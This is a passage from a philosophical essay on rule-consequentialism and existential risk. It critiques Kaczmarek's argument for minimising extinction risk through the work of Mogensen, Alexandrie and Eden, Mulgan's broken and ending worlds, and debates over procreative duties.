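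The donors do gain some safety for themselves. For someone with forty years left to live, raising the chance of avoiding extinction by Kaczmarek's 0.00001 is worth about three and a half hours of life. If the risk fell by a percentage point, the gain would be about five months. Neither gain would compensate her for losing almost a third of her well-being.

A more promising reply is that ending hunger might cost each donor very little if nearly every affluent person helped, as Hooker's test assumes. But Kaczmarek's rule tells people to minimize existential risk, and that task would not end with hunger. Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton blame the demandingness of theories like utilitarianism on the bad state of the world, including its extreme poverty. Mogensen disagrees. In the economic model in which people must save about 97 per cent of what they produce, everyone in a generation is equally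 rich and there is no emergency. Likewise, Kaczmarek's rule could keep requiring sacrifices after hunger had ended, when they would no longer feed anyone.

Liam Murphy and David Sobel offer another way to defend a demanding theory. They point out that people usually count only the burdens of doing what a theory requires, and forget the passive burdens, which come from what it permits others to do. For example, if a theory permits the rich to spend their money on luxuries, the poor bear the burden of staying poor. Sobel concludes that the demandingness objection assumes, without argument, that the claim not to have to give aid is stronger than the claim to receive it. If Sobel is right, Kaczmarek could say that his own rule removes a heavier burden than it imposes.

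This would be an awkward defence of Hooker's theory, because he relies on the demandingness objection. It also works only if the rule directs resources to the poor.

### Is ending hunger the best way to reduce the risk?

Mogensen (2020), in *Moral demands and the far future*, gives a reason to doubt that it would. Philosophers have generally assumed that utilitarianism requires the rich to give to people in extreme poverty. Mogensen argues that duties to improve the long-term future seem to override this duty, because so much more is at stake. Utilitarianism would then impose a heavy passive burden on the poor, since it would require the people who might have helped them to work on improving the long-term future instead. Neglecting the future seems to burden nobody in the same way, since different people would have been born if we had acted differently.

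Mogensen is discussing utilitarianism, but the same reasoning threatens Kaczmarek's argument, which relies on the same astronomical number of future lives. Suppose, for illustration, that spending a billion dollars on a direct approach raises the chance of survival by 0.00002, and spending it on hunger raises the chance by 0.00001. With 10¹⁶ future lives, the direct approach is ahead by 100 billion expected lives. If aid saves one person for every $5,000, the billion dollars would save 200,000 people today. Even if each of them counted five times because they were badly off, the ranking would not change. So the figures Kaczmarek uses against Hooker's limit also make the side benefits of an indirect approach almost irrelevant, and the case for ending hunger then depends on how much it reduces risk.

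Kaczmarek seems to accept this standard. He writes that we should choose indirect approaches by how they affect our leverage over catastrophic risk. But showing that ending hunger increases that leverage doesn't show that it does so more than a direct approach would.

Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a rich country may have significantly larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He assumes other things are equal, but they rarely are, since saving a life in a poor country usually costs far less. Ending hunger everywhere would also change the world in ways that saving one life does not. Still, Beckstead's work gives Kaczmarek little reason to think that the most valuable ripple effects begin with the poorest people.

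Kaczmarek's claim is more credible for a whole society than for a single donor. Direct projects can use only so much money, because there are only so many nuclear sites to inspect and laboratories to make safer. If nearly everyone followed the rule, institutions could probably pay for the best direct projects and still have a lot left for ending hunger. People might also accept a demanding rule more readily if they could see that it helped feed people. But ending hunger would be only part of the programme, and the rest would still require sacrifices without noticeably improving anyone's daily life.

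### Bed nets and the size of the future

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether reducing extinction risk does more for the long run than anything else. Their paper appeared in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They grant that more good lives make the world better, whenever people live them, but they criticize the assumption that the population would recover from any catastrophe smaller than extinction. Many people think extinction is uniquely bad for the long run because they make this assumption. If humanity did not recover, a smaller catastrophe could also have permanent effects.

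Alexandrie and Eden compare catastrophes by a long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction destroys 100 per cent of both, so its ratio is 1. If a war killed half of humanity and the population soon recovered, the ratio would be close to 0, because almost the whole future would be unaffected. If the population stayed half as large as it would otherwise have been, the ratio would be 1. They show that the ratio measures how much good an extra donation does if governments already divide their safety budgets in the best way for people alive now. Governments will then have spent more wherever it saves more current lives, so the remaining difference between a donor's options is how long the harm would last.

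Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. The paper compares three models:

- **Malthusian model:** Natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers.
- **Social determinants model:** Social norms determine family size. Survivors have no reason to have more children than before, so the loss is permanent.
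- **Barro-Becker model:** Parents value both children and their own consumption. A shortage of workers raises wages, so survivors can afford more children but lose more income when they take time off to raise them. With the values that Alexandrie and Eden choose, the population partly recovers if the catastrophe kills less than about 13 per cent of people, but the loss grows if it kills more.

The result most relevant to aid concerns catastrophes that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before and earn the same wage. In the economic models, survivors would therefore have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population would stay 50 per cent smaller. In his own summary, Alexandrie adds that all three models predict no recovery only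 if the catastrophe also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

The same logic applies to adding people and capital together. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a programme that uses malaria nets to save lives, at about $5,000 per life, and provides $40,000 of capital for each person saved, roughly the world's average per head. At $45,000 a person, $100 pays for about 0.0022 of a life. There are 8 billion people alive today, so if the population stayed larger by the same proportion throughout an expected 10²⁴ future lives, the $100 would add about 275 billion lives. For the same amount, Greaves and William MacAskill estimate 200 million lives from work on biosecurity and 300,000 from asteroid detection.

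On these assumptions, Kaczmarek's increase of 0.00001 in the chance of survival is worth roughly as much as a permanent increase of 0.00001 in the population. Such a population increase means saving about 80,000 people and providing their share of capital, at a cost of $3.6 billion.

Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their estimate literally. It requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely, and they admit that the programme may be politically impractical. An online commentary, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also questions their use of a separate budget for each catastrophe. Money for pandemic preparedness makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics less likely together, so spending on extinction is hard to compare with spending on smaller disasters.

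Even if the estimate were correct, it would not support Kaczmarek's claim that helping the poor makes extinction less likely. The nets and capital add value by making the future population larger, which is not a reason to provide them under a rule to minimize existential risk. It might be a reason under Hooker's formula, which ranks codes by their expected effects on well-being. Somebody would also still have to pay, since Alexandrie and Eden specify that the capital must come from resources that people would otherwise have consumed. This requirement makes the programme nine times as expensive per life as the nets alone.

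## Tim Mulgan on rules for endangered futures

Tim Mulgan, a philosopher at St Andrews and Auckland, is one of the few other people who have asked what rule-consequentialism implies for the distant future. In *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, Kaczmarek cites Mulgan's 2015 article "Utilitarianism for a Broken World" three times and borrows its idea of a broken world to address readers who do not count the lives of people who may never exist.

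Mulgan does not discuss Kaczmarek's article in the main text of his own *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017), which went online less than eight weeks after it. In a note, he says he discovered the article only after finishing the paper. The note also describes his search of an index of philosophy publications for works from 1990 to 2015 with both "rule" and "future" in the title or abstract. Only two of the 128 results dealt with rule utilitarianism, the kind of rule-consequentialism that counts only well-being, and those were his own book *Future People* and a review of it. He names Kaczmarek's article as the one exception to this lack of other work.

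Mulgan's short book *Utilitarianism* (2020) lists Kaczmarek's article among its references, but his chapter on human extinction, *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), does not. Neither fact shows that Mulgan has replied to Kaczmarek, so readers have to compare their positions to find where they disagree.

### What to teach the next generation

While Hooker asks which code would be best if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it, Mulgan asks which moral code we should teach the next generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this approach to Mulgan and a few others. On their view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would have the highest expected value if we taught it to everyone except people with serious cognitive or motivational deficits.

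Mulgan writes that he idealizes "our teaching, not their response to that teaching". We suppose that everyone is taught the code, and then predict how real people would react. Some will accept it, some will misunderstand it, and others will ignore it, so Mulgan does not need to choose an acceptance rate such as 90 per cent. Holly Smith pointed out in 2010 that the effects of 90 per cent of people accepting a code depend on what the other 10 per cent believe. If their rules are nearly the same, conflicts will be rare, but if their rules are very different, society will need much more enforcement. Hooker has to make an assumption about those people, whereas Mulgan avoids this problem by treating their beliefs as one of the results of the teaching.

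The change affects Kaczmarek's argument because it alters how the difficulty of teaching a rule enters the calculation. Hooker takes widespread acceptance as given and counts the burden of achieving it against the rule, so Kaczmarek can say that this burden, however large, is tiny compared with the value of humanity's future. On Mulgan's approach, the difficulty of teaching a rule mainly reduces the good it does, because fewer people follow it.

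Suppose everyone has the same income, and a moderate rule requires people to give a tenth of it to projects that make extinction less likely. If 60 per cent of people comply, the rule raises 6 per cent of all income. A stricter rule requires people to give half, but only 8 per cent comply, so it raises 4 per cent. The moderate rule is better no matter how many people could live in the future, since a larger future makes both rules more valuable in the same proportion. But if 15 per cent of people complied with the stricter rule, it would raise 7.5 per cent. With stakes as high as those Kaczmarek describes, the extra money could easily justify the heavier burden. So Mulgan's approach limits what a code can demand, but the limit is the point where demanding more would achieve less, and that could be well above Hooker's limit.

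In another respect, Mulgan's approach helps Kaczmarek. Under Hooker's formula, the burdens of a demanding rule recur in every generation, which weakens Kaczmarek's case. Mulgan asks only what to teach the next generation, and he expects each later generation to face different possible futures. A code taught in a dangerous century therefore doesn't have to suit a safe one, though the generations are not fully independent, because what we teach our children affects what they teach theirs.

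Mulgan expects the best code to be moderate. In *Utilitarianism for a broken future* (2010), an essay for the Club of Amsterdam, he argues that human psychology limits how demanding a code we can teach to a broad population. He also thinks that people are happier when they have rights that let them put themselves first in part of their lives. He sets the boundary of that part at a "lexical threshold", a level of well-being so important that people may disregard any option that would take them below it. Hooker adds up what someone has already sacrificed, but Mulgan's threshold depends on how well off the sacrifice would leave her, so a billionaire could have to give up a great deal.

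Mulgan is also wary of new rules. A code that has served a society well probably contains knowledge about what makes people's lives go well, so he thinks we should replace it only if we are very confident that the new one is better. This counts against a sweeping rule to minimize existential risk, because nobody has seen the effects of such a rule. But he also thinks existing rules fail to protect future people, whom he calls the most disenfranchised group of all, so he does not defend the status quo.

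### Rights in a broken world

Most modern political philosophy assumes what John Rawls called favourable conditions, in which a society can meet everyone's basic needs without sacrificing basic liberties. These conditions no longer hold in Mulgan's broken world, where the climate is chaotic and there is not enough food or drinkable water for everyone. Mulgan argues that nobody can reasonably be confident this future won't happen, though he does not predict it.

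His book *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011) consists of imaginary lectures by a professor in that future, teaching a course on the philosophers of our own time, the "affluent age". Nathanson explains in a review of the book that the people of the broken world hold a survival lottery, which selects some of them to die so that the rest will have enough. Three of the professor's students try to reconcile the lottery with Rawls's theory of justice. They consider different kinds of lottery, including one that lets people choose between a longer life with fewer resources and a shorter life with more.

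In the Club of Amsterdam essay, Mulgan explains how scarcity could lead to such rules. If there is not enough for everyone to survive, a code cannot give everyone a right to subsistence, only a fair chance of it. Suppose 100 people each need two litres of water a day, and there are only 100 litres a day. Equal shares would kill them all, while a lottery would save fifty. Liberty also becomes harder to protect, because any inefficiency in producing food, or any work spent on luxuries, now means more people die. Even if freedom usually makes an economy more productive, it is very unlikely always to produce the most food.

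A rule-consequentialist can accept these changes without changing theories. One of the professor's students argues that if consequences justify a code, people need a new code when conditions change radically. The limit on sacrifice could change too. Mulgan thinks people in a broken world would have to lower their lexical threshold, and he asks whether we should lower ours now. Suppose that insisting on seventy years of good health for ourselves leaves our descendants with only a reasonable chance of fifty years of moderate health. He asks why seventy years should be a right for us and not for them. He even raises the possibility of a survival lottery across generations, but leaves these questions to public deliberation.

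Like Kaczmarek, Mulgan arrives at heavy demands, but he does so by comparing how well off different generations are, so his argument does not need 10¹⁶ future people. The comparison also suggests a limit to these demands, because once we are no better off than our descendants will be, we no longer claim a right that we deny them. Kaczmarek's calculation has no such limit, and could require us to end up far worse off than the people we protect if enough of them depended on our sacrifice.

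Both arguments have to account for the fact that different people would live in the worse future. Mulgan thinks utilitarianism is well suited to this. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, we choose a cheap energy policy and bury nuclear waste where an earthquake releases it centuries later, killing thousands of people who would never have existed under the safe policy. A utilitarian can still say that we chose the worse future. Mulgan adds that a social contract with people in the distant future makes no sense, because they have nothing to offer us in return.

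This objection is strongest against theories that treat morality as a bargain between self-interested people. Other contractualists ask which principles people could reasonably reject. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the contractualism of Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick could give weight to people who might never exist.

### Pessimism and improvement

Mulgan (2020) holds that an adequate utilitarian ethic for the future must be "collective and pessimistic". Kaczmarek expects things to get "better, not worse", because ending harms such as hunger would also help humanity survive.

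These views are more compatible than they sound, because Kaczmarek predicts what would happen if people followed his rule, while Mulgan says which futures a moral theory must cover. Even if ending hunger halved the chance of a broken world, we would still need to know what to do if one came about.

Mulgan and Kaczmarek do differ over whether what is good for present people is also good for future people. According to Mulgan, earlier utilitarians neglected the future partly because they assumed that the two coincide. He rejects this assumption because we may be able to prevent a broken world, or make it less severe, only by making sacrifices now. In Kaczmarek's example of hunger, the interests of present and future people seem to coincide. But if we could feed everyone today only by exhausting the soil and the groundwater, ending hunger would make life better now and worse later. Kaczmarek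 needs ways of ending hunger that avoid this, and he needs them to be enough for humanity to survive. If survival also required present people to use much less energy, for example, life would get worse for many of them.

Mulgan also rejects giving future happiness less weight just because it lies in the future. In his example, with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a catastrophe 500 years from now would have to cost more than $137 billion before it was worth spending one dollar today to prevent it. He accepts that we can discount future benefits if we are confident that future people will be richer, since they will need the benefits less. In a broken world they will be poorer, so by the same reasoning their benefits should count for more.

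### When extinction is certain

Mulgan (2022), in *From Brad to worse*, introduces a harsher case, the ending world, where extinction is unavoidable and imminent but not immediate. In his book *Philosophy for an ending world* (2024), extinction is two hundred years away. He argues that this case challenges rule-consequentialism's commitment to procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether to have children. The abstract of the 2022 paper gives this conclusion without the steps, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

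In ordinary circumstances, a rule-consequentialist has good reasons to let individuals decide whether to have children. Forcing people to have children, or forbidding them to, causes great misery. And when people are free to choose, enough of them usually want children, and most of those children have good lives and grow up to support the old.

In the ending world, free choices may no longer have such good results. Suppose people live to eighty. A child born in year 120 can have a full life, but one born in year 190 will die at ten. A rule against having children after year 120 would prevent these short lives, but by year 190 the youngest people alive would be seventy, and hardly anybody would be fit enough to grow food or nurse the sick. If everyone stopped having children immediately, people who are children now would face the same problem sooner. So the ideal code might have to require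 births in some decades and forbid them in others.

Mulgan considers only briefly how rule-consequentialism might respond. It could give up procreative liberty in the ending world, just as a code for the broken world gives up the right to subsistence. The theory would remain consistent, but it would lose much of its appeal to liberals.

In his later book, Mulgan suggests a way to keep the liberty. He argues that we should start multigenerational projects to transform our traditions and values so that they will still make sense at humanity's end. Our descendants might then flourish in an ending world even if we cannot imagine doing so ourselves. If this worked, people might make good decisions about children without restrictions. However, it would not solve the practical problem of who grows the food in year 190.

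The ending world also removes the chance of survival that Kaczmarek's argument depends on. If nothing can prevent extinction, a rule to minimize existential risk has no effect, and the 10¹⁶ possible lives add nothing to its expected value. Ending hunger would still help the hungry, but it could no longer improve humanity's prospects. The burden of teaching a demanding rule could then again limit how much sacrifice morality requires, as Hooker says it does.

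This holds only if people are completely certain. Suppose they think there is one chance in 100,000 that an all-out effort would save humanity. On Kaczmarek's figures, that chance is worth 100 billion lives. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living eighty years, only about 20 billion people would live during the remaining two centuries. So the calculation would favour the effort even if it ruined all of their lives. Most people would surely think they could reasonably spend those last two centuries living well instead. That is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation in our world too.

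### Could there be a duty to have children?

In Mulgan's ending world, people die out whatever they choose. Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, considers how people's choices about having children could cause extinction. She argues that if people are free to make these choices and fertility is very low, rule-consequentialism cannot ensure that humanity survives in the long run. Very high fertility is also a problem because it can prevent the best consequences in other ways. The challenge for rule-consequentialists is to avoid both outcomes without losing the respect for individual freedom that made their theory more attractive than act-consequentialism.

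A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. More than half of all countries are now below that, according to *Declining fertility rate* (2026), an article in *Medicina y Ética*, and Spain, Italy and South Korea are below 1.4. If the whole world stayed at 1.4, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before. Eight billion people would fall below 100 million after 11 generations, or about 330 years, and humanity would die out after about 55 generations.

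Fertility above replacement cannot last either. At 2.3 births per woman, eight billion people would become about 70 trillion after 100 generations. Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, argue that any right to have children held by every generation must have limits, because such growth is eventually unsustainable. Without limits, one generation could use its right in ways that restrict the opportunities of later ones.

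Philosophers have written much more about when it is wrong to have children than about whether anyone has a duty to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* names only two exceptions, Saul Smilansky (1995) and Anca Gheaus (2015). Kaczmarek's rule raises the question of such a duty because, if low fertility threatens humanity's survival, a rule to minimize existential risk seems to require people to have more children.

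It would hardly do so today. Decline by this route takes centuries, which leaves plenty of time to respond. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, suggests that the population could shrink to hundreds of millions while living standards rose. People might need encouragement to have more children only when there were too few people left to sustain a modern civilization. The novelist Charlie Stross puts that threshold at no less than 100 million. The average can also reach 2.1 without everyone becoming a parent. Institutions could start by making it cheaper to raise children, which would help people who already want them.

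Whether that would be enough depends partly on why people have small families. If the cause is social norms, as in one of the models Alexandrie and Eden discuss, fertility may not recover on its own as the population falls.

Suppose, then, that a catastrophe leaves 10,000 survivors, who average 1.4 births per woman despite every kind of support. After ten generations, fewer than 200 people would remain. Kaczmarek's argument gives the survivors no reason to stop at encouragement. If no burden of teaching or following a rule can outweigh humanity's whole future, neither can the burden of unwanted pregnancy and parenthood. A rule-consequentialist who finds this unacceptable needs a limit on sacrifice that holds however high the stakes are, and such a limit is hard to derive from consequences alone.

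Mulgan's question about what to teach suggests a gentler solution, although he does not propose it for this case. The survivors could raise their children to value family life, so that more of them would want to be parents. This would probably work better than teaching a duty that people resented, and it would not require force. But it would preserve procreative freedom only in a limited sense, since the older generation would be shaping the next one's desires to get the births it needed.
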